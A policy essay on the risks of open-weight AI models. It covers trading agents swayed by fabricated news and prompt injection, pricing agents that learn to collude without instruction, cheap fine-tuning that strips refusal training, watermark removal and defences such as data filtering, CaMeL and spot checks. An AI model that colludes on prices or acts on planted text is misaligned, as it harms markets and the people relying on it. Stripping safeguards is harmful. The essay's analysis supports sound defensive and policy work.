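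Wang and Saxena assumed a much weaker attacker, who can post in public but doesn't know the agent's prompt, model or weights. They tested about 10,000 decisions on 15 American shares, mostly with a simple agent built on OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for prompt injection. The agent's instructions were to act on news, so a false report didn't trigger the resistance that an order to ignore its rules might.

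Signs of credibility mattered more than the claim itself. When Wang and Saxena removed these signs from an item that had always worked, but kept the claim the same, it stopped working entirely. A larger model was only a partial defence, since false factual reports still changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions. Having several agents debate the trade didn't help much, but attacks succeeded only 9% of the time when one agent combined the others' reports before trading.

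These results suggest that open weights give an attacker little extra help against today's simple agents, because the attacker can fool them without practice. The private practice that open weights allow would help more against an agent that checks its sources, because most false stories would fail and the attacker would have to find one that works.

The 62% includes any change in the trade or its size, so the attacker didn't necessarily get the trade they wanted in each case. On average, an attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of a $20,000 account. One account that size can't move the price of a large company's shares, so the attacker would need many agents to make the same mistake at once.

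### When many firms use the same model

Suppose 100 firms each run a trading program that has a 10% chance of treating a particular false headline as true and selling. If the programs' errors are independent, about ten will sell, and the other 90 can buy from them. If all 100 programs are built on the same public model and it classifies the headline the same way in each, there is a 90% chance that none of them sell and a 10% chance that they all do. The average number of sellers is the same in both cases, but with the shared model the price can collapse because hardly anyone is left to buy.

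Firms can reduce this risk by using different prompts, data and further training. But retraining doesn't reliably remove a model's political slant, and it may not remove a vulnerability to certain headlines either. Switching to another model may also help less than it seems. Wang and Saxena's other study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), cites research in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones because they made similar errors.

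Wang and Saxena gave the same trading position to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All three sold everything after one fake headline. They also sold after reading the fake press release that in 2000 cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In a simulated market of 400 agents that made decisions the way these models did, a single fake headline caused a crash every time.

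The trading pause that American exchanges apply to shares of large companies never started in 300 of these simulated runs. Automatic halts and strict loss limits that worked outside the model prevented the crashes. Wang and Saxena also simulated a crash with no attacker, in which 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a 9.2% drop to 17.3%.

The simulation makes the danger look greater than it probably is now. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions. Real agents own different shares, check the news at different times and trade alongside people who may see a bargain.

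The problem also applies to closed models, since many firms can rent the same one. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns about heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers. A closed model's provider could correct a dangerous weakness for all its customers at once, but a faulty update could also suddenly change how they all trade.

### Programs that learn not to compete

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where a few speculators have private information about what an asset is worth. If they all buy heavily, the price soon reaches that value and none of them earns much. They would all earn more if they all bought cautiously, but each is tempted to buy more while the others hold back.

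The speculators were Q-learning programs, which try out different trades, record how much profit each brings in a given situation, and increasingly repeat the most profitable ones. They learned to hold back and earned more than they would have by competing, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

This happened in two ways. Sometimes the programs learned something like a threat. They traded cautiously until the price suggested that another program had stopped doing so, and then traded aggressively. In other conditions they learned badly. A program that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck stopped making such trades, and because all the programs learned in the same way, they all became too cautious.

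Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs had none. Other traders face less accurate prices whether or not the programs' behavior counts as collusion, but the distinction matters more in court because competition law mostly punishes agreements.

Language models that set the prices of competing products can also keep those prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that agents built mainly on OpenAI's closed GPT-4 did this over many rounds of pricing without instructions to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that Q-learning programs often need long training before they can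 collude, while a firm can use a language model straight away. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several products divided the market between them.

Neither Dou and colleagues' result nor Fish and colleagues' depends on open weights or on anyone intending to manipulate a market, and the Q-learning traders weren't language models. Open weights could matter if a firm knew which public model its rival used for pricing and practised influencing a copy of it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a rival shifted a pricing agent's decisions by changing how market data was presented, without altering any numbers. A competition authority could use the same public model to test whether copies of it raise prices together.

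### What regulators have found

Regulators are worried about AI trading but have found little that runs without people. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) found that trading firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding support and surveillance. It warned that firms may rely on AI more directly if it starts to outperform their older models, which would increase the risk that many firms trade alike. The Bank is also helping to build a simulated market in which language models manage investments, so that central banks can watch how the models behave together.

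An October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British securities markets, found more use of AI agents across financial services as a whole. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of the firms that completed the full survey used agents to support human decisions, 46% let agents act within set limits, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of such agents in the most important financial functions limited. Committee member Jonathan Hall warned that month that trading agents could collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

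The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and how firms handle incidents. In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about AI trading agents, including the risk that the agents make the same trades.

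In her 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether markets need kill switches that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She also said, when discussing cyberattacks, that open models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A developer can't switch off a model that trading firms have downloaded, so for open-weight models the kill switch would have to be at the exchange, the broker or the firm itself.

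## What does publishing the weights add to the risk of misuse?

Publishing a model makes misuse worse only if people then do harm that they couldn't or wouldn't have done without it. Closed models could have done most of the work described in the last three sections, and the false tariff report that moved markets in 2025 needed no AI. The relevant risk is therefore the marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing a model adds to what people could already do with closed models, other open-weight models or no AI.

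### Six steps for judging added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing how much publishing a model's weights adds to the risk of misuse, adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats.

Suppose a developer worries that propagandists will use its next model to fill fake news sites. It would first describe the threat, including who the propagandists are and how much money they have, since a state-funded network has more options than a lone activist. It would then describe the existing risk, since such networks already rewrite news with commercial models, and the existing defences, such as platforms that delete fake accounts. It needs all of this before it can judge whether there is evidence that open weights add to the risk. It would also ask how easily people could strengthen the defences, and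 state its assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. The disinformation study described the threat, perhaps correctly, but didn't cover existing defences or give evidence that open models had increased the risk.

The method can also count against publication. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models add considerable risk of fake sexual images. Once somebody has fine-tuned such a model to depict a particular person, others can use the altered model without any skill. The developer of a closed image model can block such requests. A fake sexual image also harms its victim as soon as it circulates, whereas a propaganda article has an effect only if people read it, so making production easier adds more risk for these images than for articles.

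In early 2024, they judged the added risk low for programs that search for software flaws, partly because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reported that new models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. A judgment about marginal risk can quickly go out of date while the published weights remain available.

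The method also doesn't weigh the benefits of publication, such as letting a claimant rerun a decision, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### A simple calculation

Kapoor and colleagues don't give a formula, but the main steps fit into a short one:

added risk = added successes × harm per success − defensive gain

Publishing a model's weights can increase successful misuse by leading to more attempts, by making each attempt more likely to succeed, or both. Suppose there are 100 influence operations a year and five reach a wide audience. If a new open-weight model leads to 20 more operations and raises the success rate from 5% to 6%, an average of 7.2 will succeed, 2.2 more than before. If researchers use the same model to expose operations and prevent one success, the net increase is 1.2.

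Operators who switch from a closed model to an open-weight one don't add to the number of misuse attempts. The CopyCop network was publishing in bulk before it moved to Llama 3, so the move added risk only if the network then published more, wrote better or avoided a shutdown that would have stopped it.

The evidence from the last three sections fills in the terms unevenly:

| | Votes and polls | Propaganda | Markets |
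|---|---|---|---|
| Added attempts | Unknown | Unknown overall; none from CopyCop, which was already active | Unknown; no confirmed case |
| Added success rate | Known in chat experiments: no gain, because the best closed models persuaded people more | Guessed: small, because CopyCop's methods improved only marginally | Guessed: small against simple trading agents, larger against agents that check their sources |
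| Harm per success | Guessed: enough to decide only a very close vote | Unknown: researchers have counted posts but not changed beliefs or policies | Known for a few hoaxes, none of them linked to an open-weight model |
| Defensive gain | Guessed: researchers can study how a fixed model persuades people | Guessed: researchers can compare suspicious articles with a model's own writing | Guessed: regulators can test whether copies of a model trade alike |

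The number of added attempts is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can count the campaigns that would not exist without open weights. If nearly all attempts fail, even a large increase in attempts may do little harm. But a few successes can cause most of the damage, so an average success rate from ordinary campaigns may be misleading.

### Why further training undoes refusals

Publication affects the number of attempts and their success rate partly because users can remove a model's safeguards. In its original training, a model learns to do many things, including some its developer would rather it didn't do. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples. It mostly makes refusal the most likely reply to certain requests and leaves the underlying ability in place. Further training can make other replies more likely again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues,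 2025) opens by quoting earlier research that calls the effect of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities.

Developers have tried to go further with "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards failed to persist in all 21 open-weight models it tested.

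Removing the safeguards also costs far less than training the model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research that removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version for under $200.

Most users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can do it once and publish the modified model for everyone else. CopyCop probably used such a model, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

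Customers can also weaken the safeguards of some closed models, because some developers offer fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that used ten examples to weaken the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, for less than 20 cents. Skilled attackers can also often get past a closed model's safeguards without fine-tuning it. Given ten tries, they succeeded about half the time, according to the November 2025 update. But the developer of a closed model can inspect the training examples, close the customer's account or withdraw the fine-tuning service.

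Removing refusals adds less to the risk of misuse in political writing than these figures suggest, because closed models already write arguments for ordinary policies and rewrite news with a slant. Refusals matter more for openly malicious requests.

### Monitoring, labels and recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor and ban users. For propaganda, this loss could matter more than the loss of refusals, because many propaganda requests look harmless one at a time. OpenAI could expose influence operations only because the operators used its service.

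Suppose a provider usually finds and bans an operation after six months. An equally good operation that runs a downloaded model might last a year and publish twice as much. But if the banned operators can open new accounts within a week, the ban sets them back about a week. Nobody has measured how long bans set operations back, so we can only guess at the value of monitoring. Monitoring also keeps some of its value after the weights are published, because a cloud host that rents out an open-weight model can see which model its customers use and close their accounts.

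Publishing the weights also makes it harder to label AI-made content reliably. A closed service can add a watermark to its output, such as a slight statistical preference for certain words that a detector can recognise, or an invisible pattern in an image. Someone who runs the weights themselves can leave the watermark out or train the model to stop producing it. Tse and colleagues argue that the loss of watermarks makes disinformation harder to recognise and a campaign harder to trace.

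The loss is only as large as the protection labels would have given. The November 2025 update warns that people can remove or forge labels with fairly simple editing, and a propagandist could have another model reword a watermarked article. A label would have been more useful on the fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, because a news desk could have checked it within minutes. But that example concerns image models more than the language models that public offices use to draft decisions.

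Finally, a developer can't recall a published model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this for its open-weight model gpt-oss, which Casper and colleagues report was getting more than three million downloads a month.

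When publishing a model, a developer therefore has to judge its risk for as long as people might use it, including with tools that don't exist yet. In two years the model may be weaker than every free alternative, and its copies would then add little risk. But comparing each new model only with the last one can hide a steady rise in risk. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that small increases from successive releases can add up. If each of ten releases made successful campaigns 7% more common, every release would look almost harmless, but the number of successful campaigns would nearly double.

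### Making removed abilities harder to restore

A developer could try to keep a model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program flagged documents with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version, the researchers dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training text. In another, for the last part of training, a second program read the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

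The filtered models did much worse on questions on the removed subject and about as well as before on unrelated tests. They also resisted retraining on 305 million tokens of text about that subject, over 10,000 rounds of adjustments to the weights. The best earlier safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much retraining.

But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text the models originally learned from. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the protection would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume suitable text is available, and O'Brien and colleagues think collecting it may be the real obstacle. The dataset O'Brien and colleagues used for their tests, including its questions, cost its makers more than $200,000.

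Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect grew with model size. Retraining on the missing data restored nearly all the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues call the protection moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the right data.

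Other results suggest that developers can make unwanted knowledge harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering was up to ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method, with a larger advantage in larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with repeated training against the unwanted knowledge while the model was still learning everything else. With a 1-billion-parameter model and medical text, restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as much retraining text as it did after filtering alone. Nobody has tested this on O'Brien's larger models, but if the same factor applied, a $100 attack would cost about $2,000, which might stop a hobbyist but not an intelligence agency.

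### Would filtering work for persuasion?

These successes all concern specialised knowledge, mostly in biology and medicine. A developer can list terms that appear in papers on dangerous viruses and rarely anywhere else. No similar list would identify persuasive writing, because it includes speeches, court judgments, advertisements, product reviews and letters to the council. A model trained without such text would also be poor at explaining to a claimant why an office had refused her benefits.

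O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason to expect filtering to fail for persuasion. They distinguish precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents, from broad tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Filtering seems to work much better on precise knowledge. When they tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic content, the filtered models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. Persuasion takes skill, so it isn't quite a tendency, but it is closer to one than to a set of facts about viruses.

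The persuasion experiments suggest the same thing, because models moved opinion most when they made many factual claims. A developer could make a model less persuasive by making it less knowledgeable or fluent, but it would then be of little use to a public office. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computers is to defending them. Persuading is probably at least as hard to separate from explaining.

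Propagandists could also get around a filter more easily than someone who wanted to restore dangerous biological knowledge. O'Brien's filtered models could still use facts that someone put in the prompt. Likewise, the article that CopyCop's model rewrote supplied the facts it needed about an event. Text for retraining would be easy to find, since Russian state media publish it every day and a public dataset of persuasive arguments already exists.

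Filtering could still help with narrower problems. A developer could remove known propaganda sites from the training text so that the model picks up less of their slant. This would protect an agency that uses the model but do little to stop a propagandist from asking the model for the same slant.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Publishing the weights adds more risk when the model lets the public do things they couldn't do before. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones and noted that the gap had shrunk. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio and colleagues, July 2026) put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

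The delay between closed models and open-weight ones matters most when a task has only just become possible. If a closed model becomes able to break into a news agency's account, as hackers did in 2013, defenders may have only months to prepare before anyone can download a model that can do the same.

Propaganda depends less on the newest abilities. The smallest Llama 3, from 2024, was already good enough for CopyCop. The results of the largest persuasion experiment imply that doubling the computing power used for a model's original training would add only about half a point of opinion change on a 100-point scale, although better training after that stage can matter more. Most campaigns fail because nobody reads them, so better arguments would help them little, and a popular account would help more than getting a newer model a few months earlier.

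Tse and colleagues suggest testing an open-weight model most intensively if it beats the closed ones, and more lightly if it is well behind them. This is sensible where lack of ability is what limits misuse. For propaganda it could miss the main change, because even an open-weight model that is a year behind lets people work without a provider watching. A fair comparison would consider test scores and also the monitoring and bans that customers of a closed model are subject to.

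### Publish, stage or restrict?

The US government considered restricting open-weight models in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor these models and act as they improved. The agency's report responded to an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025, and it dealt with much weaker models than today's.

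The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes a dilemma for governments: acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. It makes no policy recommendations. Tse and colleagues cite it for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could still be public, but those above a set danger threshold would go only to vetted researchers or run in a controlled environment where people can use them without getting the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous to publish at all, which would leave most of the world without them.

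Tse and colleagues use a similar idea to sort models into three zones. Developers publish green-zone models, release yellow-zone models in stages or to selected users, and hold back red-zone models. The dangers that can put a model in the red zone include large-scale persuasion and manipulation. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, staged the release of its own GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety checks.

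Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, opposes restrictions that offer no supervised alternative. He argues that they would push people towards unsupervised tools and make poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs. He instead proposes building checks into the chips to verify what has been run on them, and setting up an international body similar in role to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

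### Testing the arguments

Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open weights are safe, and that by the time the harm is obvious it may be too late to act. There is some support for this in the public record, because outsiders rarely learn about a campaign that uses a downloaded model.

The argument is weaker for political text than for biology. Propagandists already have Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models, and no release rule can take them away, so holding back the next model would deny them only its improvements. Proof of safety is also hard to define for political text. A developer can test whether a model answers questions about dangerous viruses, but any model that can write a clear letter in favour of a housing policy can also write a persuasive one. A test for persuasive writing would therefore either block every useful model or be too lenient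 to block any.

Staged release has a similar limit. Security companies with early access to a model can find and fix software flaws before attackers get the model, but a delay of a few months offers no comparable way to protect voters from propaganda. Platforms could use the time to learn how the model writes, although a propagandist could later change its style with fine-tuning. Still, a short delay does the public little harm and could be valuable for a model with a new ability, such as running hundreds of believable accounts without supervision.

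Gomes is most convincing about public bodies with few alternatives. A city without a suitable data centre nearby can run a small open-weight model on an ordinary server. If it lost that option, it would have to send residents' files to a foreign company or do without the model. A government deciding on restrictions should consider this loss, which a calculation of misuse risk leaves out.

Gomes's evidence that restrictions would simply move misuse elsewhere is weaker. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. These cases show that people get around rules about hardware and office software, but not what a propagandist would do without open weights. Gomes also fears that activity would move to places where nobody can inspect it, but this is already true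 when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer. If restrictions pushed some operators back to commercial services, providers would have a better chance of catching them.

His chip-based checks would work best for models that need a large data centre. They would do little about the smallest Llama 3, which runs on a good laptop and on chips that people bought before anyone could add such checks.

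## Under what conditions could a public body rely on an open-weight model?

A public body can reasonably use an open-weight model to sort letters and, with more care, to advise officials. It should let a model make very few decisions alone. For each use, it has to consider how much harm a mistake would do before somebody corrected it, what people could gain by manipulating the model, and whether the person affected would notice a mistake and could appeal.

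### Sorting

A model that misfiles 2% of an office's 10,000 letters a month will misfile 200. If the wrong team receives a letter and forwards it, the sender loses a day or two, and nobody gains much by causing the mistake. Wrongly marking a letter as needing no action is more dangerous because nobody will read it, so staff should regularly read a sample of the letters marked this way.

Sorting cases can affect people almost as much as deciding them. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples on the EU's AI law, classes a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud as high-risk. It does so even if an official investigates every flag, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. A model that only assigns claims to officials falls outside that category.

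A public body can sometimes collect replies in a way that removes the need to sort them. The US government's resignation offer asked staff to reply by email, so a person or a model had to interpret the replies. A secure form with one button for accepting and a separate box for questions would have removed the need for a model.

### Advising

A model that advises officials is acceptable if they make fewer serious mistakes with it than without it. Testing the model alone can't show this, because officials may follow its bad advice and ignore its good advice. The public body could instead give officials old cases with known answers and show half of the officials the model's advice, including some that is deliberately wrong.

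The incentive to manipulate is manageable if the advice depends on facts the office can verify, such as rent or income, but harder to manage if the model scores a written plan. Appeals should go to a second official who hasn't seen the model's advice. If a case depends on whether someone is telling the truth, as many asylum claims do, an official should probably hear the person and decide without a recommendation from the model.

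### Deciding

An ordinary program could have decided the claim of the woman who was refused housing support because her savings were over the limit. It would only have to compare two numbers, and anyone could check the comparison. A language model might still read the amount from her bank statement, as long as she can correct the figure before the program uses it.

Simple rules can also do great harm. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, in many cases without human review. The state later examined 22,427 of these automatic findings and found that 93% were wrong. MiDAS was not a language model, and better software might have made fewer mistakes, but the agency let it trigger penalties before anyone had looked at people's cases.

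A model could more safely approve small payments and pass every doubtful case to a person. Suppose a city makes 5,000 repair grants of €200 a year. If a model working alone wrongly approved 3% of them, the city would lose €30,000. Staff reviews of 15 minutes per application would cost €37,500 at €30 an hour, and staff would make mistakes too. But if a trick for fooling the model spread and wrong approvals rose to 10%, the loss would be €100,000. The city therefore needs a cap on each grant and regular checks.

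A model shouldn't decide whether someone is held in custody, because no appeal can give back time spent in prison. It also shouldn't control a large fund alone, because the money from one successful manipulation could cover the cost of months of practice by an attacker. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) could let AI agents vote on routine proposals but have them abstain when their votes would settle a contested proposal, as Event Horizon offered to do at Arbitrum.

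### How often do people catch a wrong recommendation?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of the ratings were correct at every level of experience. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 45% for very experienced ones. Some of the scans with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, so deference to the suggestions may not explain the whole drop.

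Other research suggests a smaller effect. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of decision aids, mostly in medicine, and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no aid. If officials working alone got 10 of 100 cases wrong, an increase of that size would mean about 13 wrong decisions.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction that conflicted with other evidence when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people could defer too much to both. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which authorities had relied on a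 discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary of algorithms.

None of these experiments used long, fluent drafts like those a language model writes for a benefits office. A well-written refusal may be harder to doubt than a suggested number, but it also includes reasons that the official can check. Because the results vary, each office has good reason to measure how much its own staff defer to the model. Officials would defer less if they had to record their own view before seeing the model's, as the reviewers in Zhanhua do by drafting first, but this would lose much of the time the model was meant to save.

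### How many decisions should staff check?

An office can get some of that protection more cheaply by having officials decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the model's output or the first decision. If a share *c* of decisions is corrupted and reviewers recognise a share *d* of the corrupted ones, the chance that *n* random checks find none is:

(1 − *c* × *d*)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are corrupted and reviewers recognise every corrupted decision they check, checking 299 decisions gives the office just over a 95% chance of finding at least one that is corrupted.

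| Corrupted decisions | Share that reviewers recognise | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 598 |
| 1% | One in five | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | Half | 5,990 |

The third row uses roughly the inexperienced radiologists' success rate, and it shows why reviewers shouldn't see the model's answer. At half an hour each, 299 checks take about 150 hours and 1,497 take about 750 hours.

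Honest officials also disagree with each other. If they disagree in 10% of ordinary cases, 300 checks will turn up about 30 innocent disagreements as well as three corrupted decisions. A third person has to review all of these cases, and some of the corrupted decisions may look like ordinary differences of judgment.

Random checks are good at detecting widespread corruption but are likely to miss a single valuable fraud. If someone corrupts one decision out of 10,000, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. The office should have a person review every decision above a certain value and use random checks for the rest. It should also draw the sample after the decisions are final, so that nobody can find out which cases staff will check and behave well only in those.

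### Other safeguards inside the office

An office that fixes its model version and logs every run cannot change the model unnoticed or repeat a case until it gets the answer it wants. Earlier work on reruns and cryptographic proofs shows that outsiders can check such records, provided the office commits to them before a dispute. An open-weight model helps because no supplier can suddenly replace it. But keeping the same version also preserves its faults, so the office needs a schedule for testing and installing repairs.

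Separating an applicant's text from the office's instructions limits prompt injection. Labelling the text as "data" in the prompt is weak protection, because the model still reads everything together. In a stronger design, one model reads the application but cannot act, and a separate program controls every action. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It completed 77% of tasks on a standard test with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The design stops hidden text from triggering a payment directly, but the reading model can still report a false savings figure, so somebody has to check the facts.

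Using several models can catch a weakness that only one of them has. If a trick has a 5% chance of working on each of three models, and the models fail independently, it will work on a majority of them only 0.7% of the time. If the models share a flaw, the chance may stay at 5%. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications use a few open base models, one flaw can make them all fail at once. An office should therefore choose models from different developers, test them all with the same tricks, and send a case to a person when the models' outputs differ.

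Reasons and appeals help catch mistakes that the affected person can see. If a notice gives the savings figure and the limit, the claimant can point out that the figure includes her sister's account. A page of general reasons written by the model helps her less, and may not describe what produced the recommendation. People rarely appeal wrongful approvals, so the office also needs random checks to find them.

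An office that runs its own copy of a model can switch it off without asking the developer. This is useful only if staff can do the work without it. If the model handles 10,000 claims a month and the remaining staff can handle 2,000, managers will be reluctant to stop it, even after a serious fault. The office should keep enough trained people for urgent claims and decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown, such as two confirmed manipulations in a monthly sample. The market simulations give some support for a preset trigger, since halts and loss limits outside the model prevented crashes in them.

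### What to publish, and when

An office can publish some parts of a system at once and others later.

| Part | When to publish it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria in plain language | Before applications open | Applicants need to know what counts |
| Name and hash of the base model | Before use | Outsiders can test the same model |
| Prompt for checking eligibility | Before use | The office can verify the facts, so secrecy adds little |
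| Prompt for a competitive grant | Hash before, text after the decisions | Applicants can't practise with it in advance |
| Retrained weights | Hash before, with a copy for inspectors | Public release may expose case files and help people practise |
| Test cases | A few before, the rest when the office replaces them | A contractor could train the model to pass known tests |
| Results of spot checks | Regularly | The public can see whether errors are rising |

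The hardest choice is whether to publish retrained weights. A model fine-tuned on case files can memorise parts of them, and someone with the weights may be able to extract a claimant's name or medical history. An office shouldn't publish a retrained model unless the training cases were invented or thoroughly cleaned of personal details. Keeping the retrained weights private also makes it less useful to practise applications on the public base model, but only to the extent that the two models score applications differently.

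Under this arrangement, a claimant can no longer rerun her own case, but a tribunal could do it for her with a copy whose hash matches the one the office published. The office still holds the files, so unlike the user of a closed service, it can give them to an inspector without the developer's permission. Researchers can examine the public base model, but the inspector must also test the retrained copy, because a contractor could have added a bias or a backdoor during the retraining.

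Delayed release is safer if the next version differs substantially. If an office publishes last year's scoring model and this year's gives nearly the same scores, applicants can practise on the old one. A public office could also stage its release, as Casper and colleagues discuss for developers, by letting researchers and advice groups query the model for a few months before deciding whether to publish the weights.

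### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. A system that evaluates whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits is high-risk even if it only makes a recommendation. A chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular claim is also high-risk. A system that summarises medical reports can be exempt, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The experiments on deference suggest that an office should check whether officials do this review, as well as requiring it in a manual.

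The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* treats courts similarly. A system that drafts the reasoning of a judgment is high-risk, while one that transcribes hearings is not. A tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the judge missed can be exempt. The comments reviewers get in Zhanhua go further, because they cover the legal basis and the conclusion.

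Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must meet requirements that include logging, accuracy and human oversight. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties, because the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover systems put into service for a high-risk use (Linux Foundation Europe, *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*). An office that builds its own benefits system from a downloaded model generally becomes the system's provider and takes on the heavier duties that a supplier would otherwise carry.

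The original developer of an open-weight model may owe the office less help than the developer of a closed model would. According to *Recital 104* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers of general-purpose models with a free and open-source licence are exempt from some transparency duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Not every downloadable model has such a licence, so an office should read the licence and ask for the documents it needs before it builds anything.

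Most of these requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. High-risk systems already in use on those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An office that installs a system in 2027 therefore has a reason not to change it significantly before August 2030, even if a safer model appears.

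In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for "high-impact" federal uses of AI. Agencies must test a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, unless they received a waiver. These duties depend on how the system is used and apply equally to open-weight and closed models. As with the federal hiring guidance, they apply only when the output is a principal basis for a decision. Testing how often officials depart from the model's advice would show whether this is the case more reliably than the agency's own description.

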